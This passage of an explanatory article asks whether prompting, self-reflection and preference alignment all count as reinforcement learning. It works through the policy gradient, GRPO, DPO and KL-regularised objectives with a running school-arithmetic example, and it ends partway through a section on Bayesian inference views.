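# Is reinforcement learning the common mechanism behind prompting, self-reflection and preference alignment?

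## Base models, the ways of improving them, and what it means to call one reinforcement learning

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers usually build one in two phases. In pretraining, they adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model is good at predicting how existing books, web pages and code continue. The result is called a base model. In post-training, they adjust the weights again so that the model follows instructions, answers in ways people prefer, or gets more problems right. Users can also improve the output without changing the weights, by rewording the request (prompting) or by having the model criticise its first attempt and try again (self-reflection).

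Researchers disagree about how these improvements relate. Some hold that they are all forms of reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which a system tries things, receives scores and shifts towards whatever scored well. Others describe them as probabilistic inference, as imitation of selected examples, or as separate mechanisms. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about what "a form of reinforcement learning" means, and no experiment can settle the question of meaning.

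### What a base model does

A base model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Base models are usually trained on 5 to 50 trillion tokens of text, sometimes more, according to *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026). Nothing in that training marks an answer to a question as better than any other likely continuation.

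Lambert's example is an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B completed it with George W. Bush and then continued the pattern with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, output Bush's name and the dates of his presidency, then stopped.

Another example is an arithmetic question from *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026). If 834 students take music and they make up two-thirds of a school, how many students does the school have? One third is 417, so the answer is 1,251. An easy mistake is to take two-thirds of 834, which gives 556. In training text, a question like this might be followed by a worked solution, a bare number from an answer key, or the next exercise on the sheet. A base model gives each of these continuations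 some probability, so a single sample could be any of them.

The first few tokens matter a great deal, because everything later depends on them. If x is the prompt, c the opening of the response and y the rest, then

p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) · p(y | x, c)

A model can be very good at continuing from some opening c and still do badly overall, because it seldom produces c. Wang and colleagues measured this on Olmo-3-7B, an open base model. It solved 42% of MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems, when given no opening. It solved 78% with the same weights when they supplied two opening tokens (a full stop with a blank line, then "Okay"). A version trained with RL from the same base solved 75%. So at least for this model and this test, the score without a supplied opening understated what the model could produce.

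"Base model" is a slightly imprecise term, though, and two experiments that both start from one may start from quite different models. A model that has only ever predicted text may still have predicted many worked solutions. In the later part of Olmo-3-7B's pretraining data, Wang and colleagues found synthetic reasoning examples, 83% of which opened with "Okay". *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) compared how often several base models answer a question rather than just continue the text. Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often when a suitable template surrounded the question. Qwen2.5 models answered every time with no template, and DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had the lowest rate without one, looked closest to a pure text predictor.

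How good a base model looks also depends on how many tries it gets. The standard measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Lambert, in *Lecture 5*, gives the usual estimate for one problem when n samples contain c correct ones:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 4 of 16 samples are right, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is about 73%. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls pass@1 "accuracy" and pass@16 "coverage". Accuracy measures how often a user gets a right answer from one request, while coverage is closer to a measure of what the model is able to solve, though it also counts lucky guesses as solutions.

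### Four ways of getting a better answer

The method that takes the least effort is a chain-of-thought prompt. The user adds "Think step by step" to the school question, and the model writes out intermediate reasoning before its answer. Once the text includes "one third is 417", 1,251 is a much more likely continuation than it was after the question alone. The weights don't change, and nobody scores anything. The instruction works because of what followed such phrases in the training text. Wang and colleagues showed this fairly directly by replacing "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in a portion of Olmo-3-7B's training data and retraining the model on it. With the prompt "Think duck duck goose", the model scored 6% on MATH-500 without the edit and 17% with it. The edited model scored 15% with "Think step by step".

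Self-reflection also works through the prompt. Suppose the model's first attempt gives 556. A program adds that attempt to the prompt and asks the model to find mistakes. The model may then write that a school cannot have fewer students than its own music classes, and revise the answer to 1,251. Only the context has changed, and it now contains a draft and a criticism. The signal comes from the same model that made the mistake, unless somebody adds outside information such as a test result.

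Preference alignment changes the model's weights. People compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers then train a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a score r, to predict these choices. The predicted probability that answer a beats answer b is σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ turns any number into a probability. The language model is then trained to produce answers that score well. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A related method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains on the pairs without a separate reward model. According to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, OpenAI's InstructGPT took about 10,000 example answers to teach the question-and-answer format, comparisons on 33,000 prompts for the reward model, and 31,000 prompts for the RL stage. The training signal in RLHF is an estimate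 of human judgement, which can be wrong. A rater who doesn't do the sum can prefer a fluent explanation of the wrong answer, 556, to a clumsy explanation of the right one, 1,251. The scores are also purely relative, because adding the same constant to every answer's score for a given prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged (Zhao, 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*).

RL with a checked answer, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), also changes the weights, but a short program computes the reward. The program extracts the final number, compares it with 1,251, and returns 1 or 0. For code, it runs tests. Lambert describes the training as a loop that samples several answers to each question, updates the model towards the correct ones, and repeats with the same questions, sometimes hundreds or thousands of times. Because the program checks only the answer, a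 muddled derivation that happens to end in 1,251 earns the full reward.

### Reinforcement learning from the ground up

RL needs a policy and a reward. The policy gives the probability of each possible action in each situation, and the reward is a number that scores what happened. Lambert's textbook illustrates both with a thermostat that should hold a room at 70°F. The situation is the current temperature, and the actions are turning the heater on and turning it off. At first the policy chooses between them at random. Over many rounds, turning the heater on in a cold room earns more reward than turning it off, so training makes the policy more likely to turn it on when the room is cold.

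A language model is already a policy in this sense. The situation is the prompt, the action is usually the whole response, and a person, a reward model or an automatic check supplies the reward. But the match with RL is not exact. The thermostat's action changes the next temperature, whereas a response to one prompt normally has no effect on the next, though it can when the model is trained on tasks with many turns. The thermostat also learns from scratch, while a language model has already been trained on trillions of tokens of text. Lambert concludes that RLHF borrows heavily from RL's formulas and optimisers but is implemented very differently from traditional RL.

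The quantity to increase is the expected reward: the sum, over all possible responses y, of p(y | x) times r(y). Write ∇ for the direction in which to nudge the weights so as to increase whatever follows it. Because ∇p = p ∇log p, the direction that raises the expected reward is

∇E[r(y)] = E[ r(y) ∇ log p(y | x) ]

This is the policy gradient. To estimate it, we sample a response, find the change to the weights that would make that response more likely, multiply that change by the response's reward, and average over many samples. The reward enters only as a number, so the checker that produces it doesn't have to be differentiable and can be a person's judgment or a string comparison.

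To see what the formula does, suppose the base model has only three possible responses to the school question. Response A finds one third and triples it, with probability 0.3. Response B divides 834 by two-thirds, with probability 0.1. Response C multiplies 834 by two-thirds and gets 556, with probability 0.6. A and B earn 1 and C earns 0, so the expected reward is 0.4. A sample of C contributes nothing to the sum, but C still becomes less likely because the probabilities must add up to one. If the model has one adjustable score per response, the average update is +0.18 for A, +0.06 for B and −0.24 for C. A's score rises three times as much as B's only because the base model already produced A three times as often.

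Developers usually subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, from each reward. This makes the estimate less noisy and, as Lambert shows, can leave its expected value unchanged. GRPO, an algorithm common in reasoning work, uses the average reward for a group of responses to the same question as its baseline.

Many RL methods for language models add a second term, which gives the KL-regularised objective:

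maximise E[r(y)] − β · KL(p ‖ p₀)

The reference model p₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. The KL divergence measures how far the policy p has moved from p₀. It is the average of log p(y | x) − log p₀(y | x) over responses y sampled from p. The number β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized.

In the toy example, any mixture of A and B has an expected reward of 1, so the reward term alone doesn't distinguish between them. The KL divergence from the base model is 1.20 if all the probability is on A, but only 0.92 if it is split 75 to 25, the base model's own ratio of A to B. The penalty therefore preserves variety that the reward alone would allow the policy to lose. It also limits how much the reward changes the policy. With β at 0.1, the best policy gives the wrong answer less than once in ten thousand responses, but with β at 1 it does so about 36%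 of the time.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that the penalty is essential because without it the best possible policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output. They cite loss of fluency and diversity in tasks from translation to code generation. Zhao adds that the reward model learned from text resembling the reference model's, and its scores become unreliable on other text. This is less of a problem when a program checks the answer. Lambert reports that RLVR on single-turn maths problems usually omits the penalty (β = 0), though it is coming back in longer, agent-style training.

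### Three claims in one phrase

Someone who calls a method "a form of RL" may be making any of three claims about it.

- Same target. The method moves the model's outputs towards the distribution that RL, with a stated reward and a stated β, would reach if it ran to its optimum.
- Same update. The method changes the weights as the policy gradient does, by sampling responses from the current model and weighting each nudge by the reward.
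- Reward dependence. The improvement comes from the reward, and would weaken or reverse if the reward were false, for instance if the checker paid out for 556.

The same-target claim is informative only if the reward is specified before the model changes. For almost any change in a model's behaviour, someone can write down a reward afterwards for which the changed model is optimal, such as β times the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one. The claim also depends on the KL penalty. *Lecture 10*, from the same course as Lambert's *Lecture 5*, notes that RL's target is a reward-tilted version of the reference model only when the KL term is present, so the equivalence does not cover every RLVR run.

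Filtering, which Korbak and colleagues discuss as a way to reach a target distribution without training, shows that some of the claims can hold when others don't. A program samples responses to the school question from the base model, throws away any that do not end in 1,251, and returns the first that does. In the toy example, users now see A 75% of the time and B 25%. This is the distribution that KL-regularised RL approaches as β shrinks towards zero, so filtering has the same target. But it does not make the same update, because it never changes the model. It does depend on the reward, since if a coin toss replaced the checker, the program would return 556 in 60% of cases.

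The reverse mismatch is also possible, because a developer can follow the policy gradient exactly with a reward that is mostly noise. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists, among the surprising claims in recent work, that the reward does not need to be very accurate. Where that holds, the update is plainly RL, but the accuracy of the reward cannot fully explain the gain.

Prompts are harder to classify. A chain-of-thought prompt involves no update, and no reward that anyone could falsify while the model is answering. The only remaining criterion is the target, and equal accuracy is not enough to show that a prompt meets it. Olmo-3-7B with two supplied tokens and its RL-trained version solve similar shares of MATH-500, but they could still differ in which problems they solve and how.

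### Four views

The view that RL is the common mechanism builds on a pattern described in *The Paradigm* (jbetker, 2025), in which systems from AlphaGo to ChatGPT first learn broadly from data and are then refined by reward. The inference view, which Korbak and colleagues defend, treats the base model as a prior belief, the reward as evidence, and RL as one of several ways to compute the updated distribution. The imitation view, for which Song and colleagues supply much of the mathematics, treats suitable forms of RL as ordinary training on example text that the model generates and the reward selects. The remaining view keeps the methods distinct and gives RL a narrower role. *Position: RL Should Be Used to Adjust Foundation Models, NOT Abused* describes RL as a resource-intensive late adjustment that shifts probability towards behaviour the model can already express.

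## The view that reinforcement learning is the common mechanism

The case for this view starts from a two-stage pattern that the blogger James Betker described in March 2025, in which a model first learns broadly from data and is then refined by reward. By then, according to Betker, the leading laboratories had started to make the second stage general too. They rewarded a model for solving maths problems, writing working code and operating a computer, rather than for winning one game, and the resulting models also improved on tests of law, biology and economics.

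Betker argues that rewards change what the model learns. Prediction teaches it the distribution of some data, whereas RL teaches it to produce sequences of tokens that tend to reach a goal. Betker suspects that the most important result is error correction. A model trained on human text learns how competent writers continue from situations they create, but it sees much less of what they would do after a mistake they would never have made. Suppose the model is answering the question about the 834 music students and, through an unlucky sample, starts to multiply by two-thirds. Few worked solutions contain that slip followed by a recovery, so the model has to continue from a situation its training hardly covered. Betker calls this "falling off the manifold". RL trains on the model's own attempts, including those with slips. If the model corrects the slip and still reaches 1,251, the attempt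 earns the reward, and that kind of recovery becomes more likely. Betker points to how reasoning models write "but" or "maybe" and then recheck their earlier steps.

This is plausible, but the essay contains no experiment, and it does not separate practice on one's own mistakes from reward, though a model can have one without the other. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) used such practice without reward to train a small model (4 billion weights) to fix software bugs over many turns. At each turn, either the small model or a stronger teacher model, chosen at random, acted. Whichever acted, the teacher also supplied the action that the small model learned to imitate. The small model therefore saw corrections in situations it had helped to create.

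The trained model resolved 27.3% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, compared with 22.9% for ordinary imitation of the teacher's successful runs. It also stayed closer to the teacher in situations that its own actions had led to. With ordinary imitation, the divergence between the two models fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to 0.126, while with the mixed method it stayed near 0.10. GRPO reached only 11.6%, up from 11.2% before training, but the comparison is uneven because Li and colleagues ran GRPO on 293 tasks and drew on 2,338 for the other methods. So Betker seems to be right about the problem, but reward isn't the only way to fix it.

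### One update, many coefficients

The mathematical version of the view is about a year older. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, the paper that introduced GRPO, observed that the usual training methods all change a model by an update of the same form:

update = E[ (1/|y|) Σₜ w(x, y, t) · ∇ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ]

Here x is the prompt, y the response, yₜ its t-th token and |y| its length. As in the policy gradient, ∇ log p is the update that makes a token more likely. The coefficient w sets the size and sign of this update, which makes the token more likely if w is positive, makes it less likely if w is negative, and has no effect if w is zero. A training method is then defined by where the pairs of prompt and response come from, what supplies the reward, and how the algorithm turns the reward into w.

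| Method | Source of the responses | Source of the reward | Coefficient w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | Example answers | None, beyond people's choice of examples | 1 |
| Rejection sampling | The model as it was before this stage | Answer check | 1 if correct, 0 if not |
| Online rejection sampling | The current model | Answer check | 1 if correct, 0 if not |
| DPO | Pairs from the model as it was before this stage | Preference or answer check | Positive for the better response, negative for the worse |
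| PPO | The current model | Reward model | Advantage, estimated with a second network |
| GRPO | Groups from the current model | Reward model or answer check | Advantage relative to the group, plus a KL term |

PPO, or proximal policy optimization, is the older RL algorithm that OpenAI and others used for RLHF. It trains a second network, typically about as large as the language model, to estimate how well a response will do. The advantage is the amount by which the response did better than that estimate.

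DPO's coefficient is less obvious. Let d be the change in the log-probability of a response since the start of this stage, averaged over its tokens. Up to a constant factor, the size of the coefficient is

σ(β · d(worse) − β · d(better))

At the start nothing has changed, so both values of d are zero and the coefficient is 0.5. As the model comes to favour the better response, the coefficient shrinks towards zero, and pairs that the model already separates stop mattering. (DPO's inventors derived its loss from the KL-regularised objective, so its connection with RL goes deeper than this table.)

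Shao and colleagues concluded that all of these methods are "either direct or simplified RL techniques". They also used the form to run a fairly well-controlled comparison on a model with 1.3 billion weights, changing one component at a time. Early in training, rejection sampling did about as well with samples from the starting model as with fresh ones, but it did clearly worse with them later. This is expected, because the current model is nearly the same as the starting model at first and becomes less similar as training continues. GRPO, which can make wrong answers less likely and vary the size of each adjustment, did better than online rejection sampling, which only reinforces right answers and does so equally.

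### A GRPO group worked by hand

GRPO dispenses with PPO's second network and takes the group's average reward as the expectation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model answers the school question four times. The first answer is 1,251 and earns a reward of 1. The other three are 556 and earn 0, so the mean reward is 0.25. The squared deviation from the mean is 0.5625 for the correct answer and 0.0625 for each wrong one. These average to 0.1875, so the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The four advantages add up to zero. *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) gives a shortcut for right-or-wrong rewards. If a share q of the group is correct, the advantages are √((1 − q)/q) for correct responses and −√(q/(1 − q)) for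 the rest. Here q is one quarter, so the formulas give √3 and −√(1/3), the same values as above.

Every token in a response receives that response's advantage. If the correct answer opens with a pointless remark, the remark becomes more likely along with the arithmetic. The original version also divides each response's total by its length, so a token in a long response counts for less than a token in a short one.

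Rare outcomes get the largest coefficients. If three of the four answers had been right, each would have received 0.58 and the one wrong answer −1.73. If all four answers are wrong or all four are right, every reward equals the mean, so the deviations are zero and the model learns nothing from the question. GRPO therefore doesn't help a model with a problem it never solves.

Two further parts of GRPO keep the model from changing too much. When the algorithm takes several steps on one batch, the sampled responses gradually go out of date. GRPO therefore divides each token's current probability by its probability at sampling time, and stops pushing the probability further once this ratio leaves a narrow band. This is called clipping, and PPO does it too. A KL term also pulls the model's token probabilities back towards those of the reference model. With 64 responses per question and a KL strength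 of 0.04, Shao and colleagues raised the 7-billion-weight DeepSeekMath model from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH benchmark.

### The Unified Policy Gradient Estimator

Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, split the coefficient into separate pieces, and claimed that SFT and RL are instances of a single optimisation process. Their Unified Policy Gradient Estimator is

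update = M · (1/q) · A · ∇p

where q now stands for a probability. M is a mask, equal to 1 or 0, which switches off a token when an update on it looks unsafe, as clipping does. A is the advantage. ∇p is the direction that raises the probability of the token, and it is the same in every method. The denominator q rescales that direction. SFT sets q to the model's current probability p, sets A to 1 and leaves the mask on. Because ∇p / p equals ∇ log p, this gives back the ordinary SFT update, which pushes hardest on tokens the model finds unlikely. PPO and GRPO set q to the probability the token had when the model sampled it. Some methods that feed other people's solutions into RL set q to 1, because nobody knows how probable the solution was for whoever wrote it. Lv and colleagues concede that this last choice introduces a lot of bias.

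They derive the estimator from an objective that they say all post-training methods share:

maximise E[r(y)] − μ · KL(p_demo ‖ p)

Here p_demo is the distribution that the demonstrations came from, and μ sets how closely the model should stick to it. The two distributions stand in the opposite order from the usual KL penalty, so the average runs over demonstrations and not over the model's own samples. The order matters, because it makes the gradient split neatly in two:

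E over the model's samples [ r(y) ∇ log p(y | x) ] + μ · E over demonstrations [ ∇ log p(y | x) ]

The first term is the policy gradient and the second is SFT. The algebra is fine, but adding RL and imitation together doesn't show that one is a case of the other. If the reward is set to zero, only imitation remains. Someone who thinks imitation is a separate mechanism can accept the whole derivation and say that half of the common objective is that mechanism. Lv and colleagues are fairly candid about this in an appendix, where they say they "slightly abuse the notion of policy gradient" to fit SFT in.

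### If context is part of the policy

All of these formulas describe changes to a model's weights, but prompting and self-reflection leave the weights alone. Defenders of the view include them by appealing to the definition of a policy as a rule from inputs to output probabilities. If the user's question is x, the weights are θ and the rest of the context is c, the probability of response y is p(y | x, c; θ). Changing c alters the answers to x, just as changing θ does. By this definition, adding "Think step by step" changes the policy, and so does adding a stored note that a school can't have fewer students than its music classes.

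The Memento-Team wrote this out in *Memento-Skills* (2026), for an agent that keeps a library M of reusable instructions and code:

π(a | s, M) = Σ_c μ(c | s, M) · p(a | s, c)

In each situation, the agent retrieves an item from the library with some probability, and the frozen model then picks an action. If the library grows or its contents improve, the overall policy changes while the model stays the same. The team describes reading from the library as policy improvement and writing to it as policy evaluation, the two alternating steps of policy iteration, a classical RL algorithm. The learned library scored 13.7 percentage points higher than a static version on GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 20.8 points higher on Humanity's Last Exam. The team also cites a convergence theorem, but it covers only the choice among stored items and doesn't guarantee that the model will write good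 ones.

Other papers use RL's terms in much the same way. In *NLPG* (natural-language policy gradients, 2026), the "policy" is a memory of text instructions. The memory stays fixed while the agent works through a set of tasks, and then a critic model turns the failures into written corrections. Reflexion, which stores a model's criticism of its failed attempts for the next try, has a similar structure.

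The closest copy of an RL algorithm is the method in *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025), from the Youtu-Agent Team at Tencent. It samples a group of answers and scores them as GRPO does. The model then summarises the answers, explains why some succeeded and others failed, and condenses the explanation into a short piece of advice. This step replaces GRPO's calculation of advantages. The model adds the advice to a library that is included in later prompts, or uses it to revise or delete an older entry. Groups in which every answer scored the same produce no advice, just as they produce no gradient in GRPO.

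The team ran this for three steps on 100 maths problems, with DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus and a code tool, at a cost of about $18. The score rose from 80.0% to 82.7% on the AIME 2024 competition and from 67.9% to 73.3% on AIME 2025. These are small gains in absolute terms, because each competition has only 30 problems. The variants are more informative:

| Version | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
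| No advice | 80.0 | 67.9 |
| Advice the model wrote without practising | 79.8 | 67.3 |
| Practice without the correct answers | 80.7 | 68.9 |
| Practice on one answer at a time, without a group | 80.4 | 69.3 |
| Full method | 82.7 | 73.3 |

Most of the gain disappears when the model practises without feedback on which answers were right. This is evidence, which a definition of "policy" could not provide, that the gain depends on reward even though the model's weights never change. The pattern was weaker elsewhere. On a set of web-search questions, the full method lowered the first-try accuracy of a smaller model, QwQ-32B, from 27.5% to 25.5%.

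*Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also leaves the weights alone, but changes the model's output scores directly. Under the optimal policy for the KL-regularised objective, each response's probability is its original probability multiplied by exp(A/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. A program can do this while the model is running by adding A/β to the score of each option. This produces the same distribution as RL training on that objective would, provided the program has a good estimate of the advantage, A.

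"A form of RL" can mean three things, and the common gradient bears mainly on one of them, the claim that the methods share the same update. It establishes that claim for PPO, GRPO and online rejection sampling, which sample from the current model (or one a few steps old) and compute the gradient coefficient from the reward. SFT's update has the same form, but SFT has no varying reward and doesn't generate its own samples. Rejection sampling and DPO, as Shao and colleagues set them up, learn from samples that an earlier model produced. Prompts and stored notes involve no gradient. There is separate theoretical work on whether a model that reads scored attempts in its prompt internally carries out something like a policy-gradient step, but the argument from context neither depends on it nor supports it.

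The claim that the target is the same holds for *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* if its advantage estimates are accurate, but it doesn't obviously hold for a library of advice. The Youtu-Agent Team compares the frozen model's steadying influence to the KL penalty, but gives no β and no target distribution to compare with the results. Only an experiment that removes or falsifies the reward can show that a method depends on it.

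### What a free coefficient can fit

The main objection to the view is that a formula with a free coefficient fits almost anything. In the three-response example, the correct responses A and B have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and the wrong response C has 0.6. Raising C's score by 0.2 and lowering the other two by 0.1 each would make the model worse, yet coefficients of −0.33 on A, −1 on B and +0.33 on C produce that average update. Every other shift of probability among the three responses, whatever its purpose, also has a set of coefficients that produces it.

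Pretraining also fits the form. With web pages as the data source and a coefficient of 1 for every token, the form reduces to ordinary next-token prediction. If fitting the form were enough to make a method RL, the base model would already be a product of RL, and the claim that RL is what improves on a base model would no longer distinguish RL from pretraining.

Conversely, *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) treats SFT as the special case of reward-weighted training in which every reward is +1 and the data are fixed. Li and colleagues use nearly the same common form, with terms for the source of the contexts, the source of the actions to learn, and the coefficient, but they describe each method as repeatedly building "a weighted supervised dataset" and training on it. The same formula therefore allows imitation to be described as a simple kind of RL or RL as an elaborate kind of imitation,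 and no measurement would distinguish the two descriptions.

The view makes testable predictions if its holders fix the reward in advance and require the samples to come from the current model. Once training has changed the model, fresh samples should work better than old ones, as Shao and colleagues found. Training on a false reward should make the model worse. Training on a question that the model always gets wrong should not improve it.

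### Whether the common form leads to better methods

Defenders can reply that a good unification is useful because it suggests methods that nobody would otherwise have tried. Lv and colleagues offer their algorithm, Hybrid Post-Training (HPT), as an example. If SFT and RL are two estimates of a single improvement direction, a training program should use whichever is more informative for each question. HPT samples eight answers to each question. In the main version, if at least one is correct, it applies RL to the eight answers. If all eight are wrong, the model would learn nothing from GRPO, so HPT applies SFT to a worked solution. For Llama-3.1-8B, a model with less mathematical training, HPT uses RL only if more than two of the eight are correct, and SFT otherwise.

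On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HPT averaged 52.7 across six maths benchmarks, compared with 44.5 for SFT alone, 43.1 for GRPO alone and 46.5 for SFT followed by GRPO. LUFFY, an earlier hybrid that mixes expert solutions into GRPO's groups, scored 49.8. On a smaller Qwen model, Lv and colleagues also tried a version that kept the switch but learned from the worked solutions by off-policy RL. It averaged 38.1, against 41.9 with plain SFT in place of off-policy RL. So plain imitation worked better than the more RL-like update on the questions the model couldn't solve.

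However, the comparison with SFT has not held up. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found two bugs in widely used training software. To save memory, the software splits each batch into pieces, and it should then add up the gradients from all of them. Because of the larger bug, it passed only the first piece's gradient to the optimiser, so SFT learned from a fraction of its data at each step. Fixing this bug alone raised the average SFT score on a set of benchmarks from 48.3 to 53.4, and fixing both raised it to 54.0. The hybrid methods ran on other software that did not have the larger bug. According to Limozin and colleagues, several papers on hybrids, including the one on HPT, had therefore compared their methods with weakened baselines.

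With corrected software, SFT alone scored 52.2 on the same six maths benchmarks, about level with HPT's published 52.7, and SFT followed by GRPO scored 57.0. Its lead over HPT was much wider on Llama-3.1-8B, where it scored 43.7 against HPT's 21.5 on the benchmarks that all the papers had reported. The two-stage pipeline still beat every hybrid on maths when the RL stage was cut from 500 steps to 50. Limozin and colleagues took HPT's scores from its paper rather than rerunning it. They did rerun LUFFY, which scored 46.3 against a published 50.1, so using published figures probably did not disadvantage the hybrids.

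This doesn't refute the common form, which describes the two-stage pipeline just as well. The coefficient is 1 on worked solutions in the first stage, and the group advantage on the model's own answers in the second. But this flexibility makes it hard to use hybrids as evidence for the unified view, because HPT's success counted in the view's favour when HPT was ahead, and the formula still fits now that the older pipeline is ahead.

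The bug-fixing agent that Li and colleagues trained better shows the value of thinking in terms of shared components. In their common form, SFT takes both the situations and the actions from the teacher, while RL takes both from the student. Their method takes the situations partly from the student and the actions from the teacher, and it beat the alternatives they ran. DAgger (dataset aggregation), an imitation-learning algorithm that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, had already used this idea, so the common form helped explain where the method fits and why it might help, but did not predict it. Li and colleagues say their aim in writing down the form is "not to claim that all post-training algorithms are identical".

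There is some direct evidence that these training methods don't share a mechanism. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025) start from Shao and colleagues' formula and compare models before and after training. They estimate how much each internal connection contributes to a model's output on maths problems that both versions solve. Over roughly the first tenth of an answer to MATH problems, the average contribution rose by 19% in a model trained with GRPO and by 14% in one trained with PPO, but fell by less than 1% in one trained with DPO. The DPO model came from a different family, so the difference may not be due to DPO alone, and the rise under GRPO mostly disappeared on a second set of problems. Still, the formula covers all three methods equally well, and it gave no reason to expect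 that DPO would leave the model's internal connections almost unchanged.

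## The view that these methods are inference from the base model

The common gradient describes how training changes a model at each step. Korbak and colleagues instead consider the model that KL-regularised RL would produce if it reached its optimum. A short formula describes that model, and it has the same form as Bayes' rule, the rule for revising a belief given new evidence.

### Where KL-regularised training ends

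For a fixed prompt, the objective is

J(p) = Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) log( p(y) / p₀(y) )

where both sums run over all possible responses y. The derivation, which *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets out line by line, takes three steps. First, write r(y) as β log exp(r(y)/β), which changes nothing. The two sums then combine into one:

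J(p) = −β Σ p(y) log( p(y) / [p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)] )

The values in square brackets need not add up to one, so they aren't yet probabilities. Call their sum Z and divide by it:

p*(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Finally, put Z · p*(y) back in place of the bracket:

J(p) = β log Z − β KL(p ‖ p*)

Training cannot change the first term. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So J is highest when p equals p*, and any increase in J brings the policy closer to p* by this measure. (The penalty in the original objective measures distance from the starting point p₀, whereas this divergence measures distance from the destination.)

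Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives the same formula by setting a derivative to zero. At the optimum p*, the quantity r(y) − β log(p*(y)/p₀(y)) is the same for every response. The penalty for making a higher-reward response more likely cancels its advantage in reward, so moving probability from one response to another would not improve the objective.

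Here are the three responses to the school question again, with β at 0.5:

| Response | Base probability | Reward | exp(r/β) | Product | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: find one third and triple it | 0.3 | 1 | 7.39 | 2.22 | 0.62 |
| B: divide 834 by two-thirds | 0.1 | 1 | 7.39 | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| C: multiply 834 by two-thirds | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.17 |

The products add up to Z, which is 3.56. The objective is 0.63 at the target and 0.40 for the untrained model. It is also 0.40 for a model that always gives A, because the penalty cancels the gain from its extra accuracy.

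A is still three times as likely as B, because the formula multiplies both by 7.39. The relative probability of any two responses with equal rewards likewise stays the same. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes this as preserving the base policy while tilting it exponentially by the reward.

A response with probability zero stays at zero whatever its reward. Language models seldom give a response a probability of exactly zero, but a rare response can also stay rare. Suppose a fourth response, also correct, has a base probability of one in a million. Its target probability is about two in a million, and no β can raise it above 2.5 in a million, because A and B rise by the same factor. If it were the only correct response, a small enough β would make it nearly certain, though a real training run might never sample it.

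### Prior, evidence and posterior

In Bayesian terms, p₀ is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and p* is the posterior. Korbak and colleagues express the evidence with a yes-or-no variable for whether a response is acceptable. Subtracting 1 from every reward in the example leaves p* unchanged, because Z absorbs the shift, and makes the evidence 1 for the right answers and 0.135 for the wrong ones. This is equivalent to a judge who accepts every right answer and 13.5% of the wrong ones, and p* is the distribution of the base model's responses that the judge accepts. With a larger β, the judge accepts more of the wrong answers.

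RL then amounts to variational inference, which approximates a posterior by searching a family of manageable distributions for the closest one. Here, the family is the set of distributions the network can express with some setting of its weights.

Without the KL term there is no posterior to approximate, and Korbak and colleagues stress that the resulting collapse isn't caused by poor exploration or a bad reward model. Even a model that had tried every possible response, with a perfect reward model scoring them, would maximize its reward by repeating the highest-scoring one. If response A earned a reward of 1 and response B earned 1.01, the optimum without the KL term would be to produce B every time. With the KL term weighted at β = 0.5, the 0.01 difference would shift the ratio of A to B by only 2%.

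They conclude from this that RL is the wrong name for what works. They argue that maximising reward without the divergence term gives degenerate results, while minimising a divergence works well without RL. Their example is generative distributional control, which trains a model towards an explicitly chosen target distribution and gets results comparable to KL-regularised RL.

The first half of this argument has held up less well than the second. RLVR often omits the KL penalty and still produces useful models. There are also other ways to prevent collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) agrees that the pressure toward collapse comes from the expected-reward objective and that a KL penalty merely opposes it. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that outcomes end up with probabilities proportional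 to their rewards. The KL penalty then only controls how close the model stays to its reference.

### Reaching the target without training

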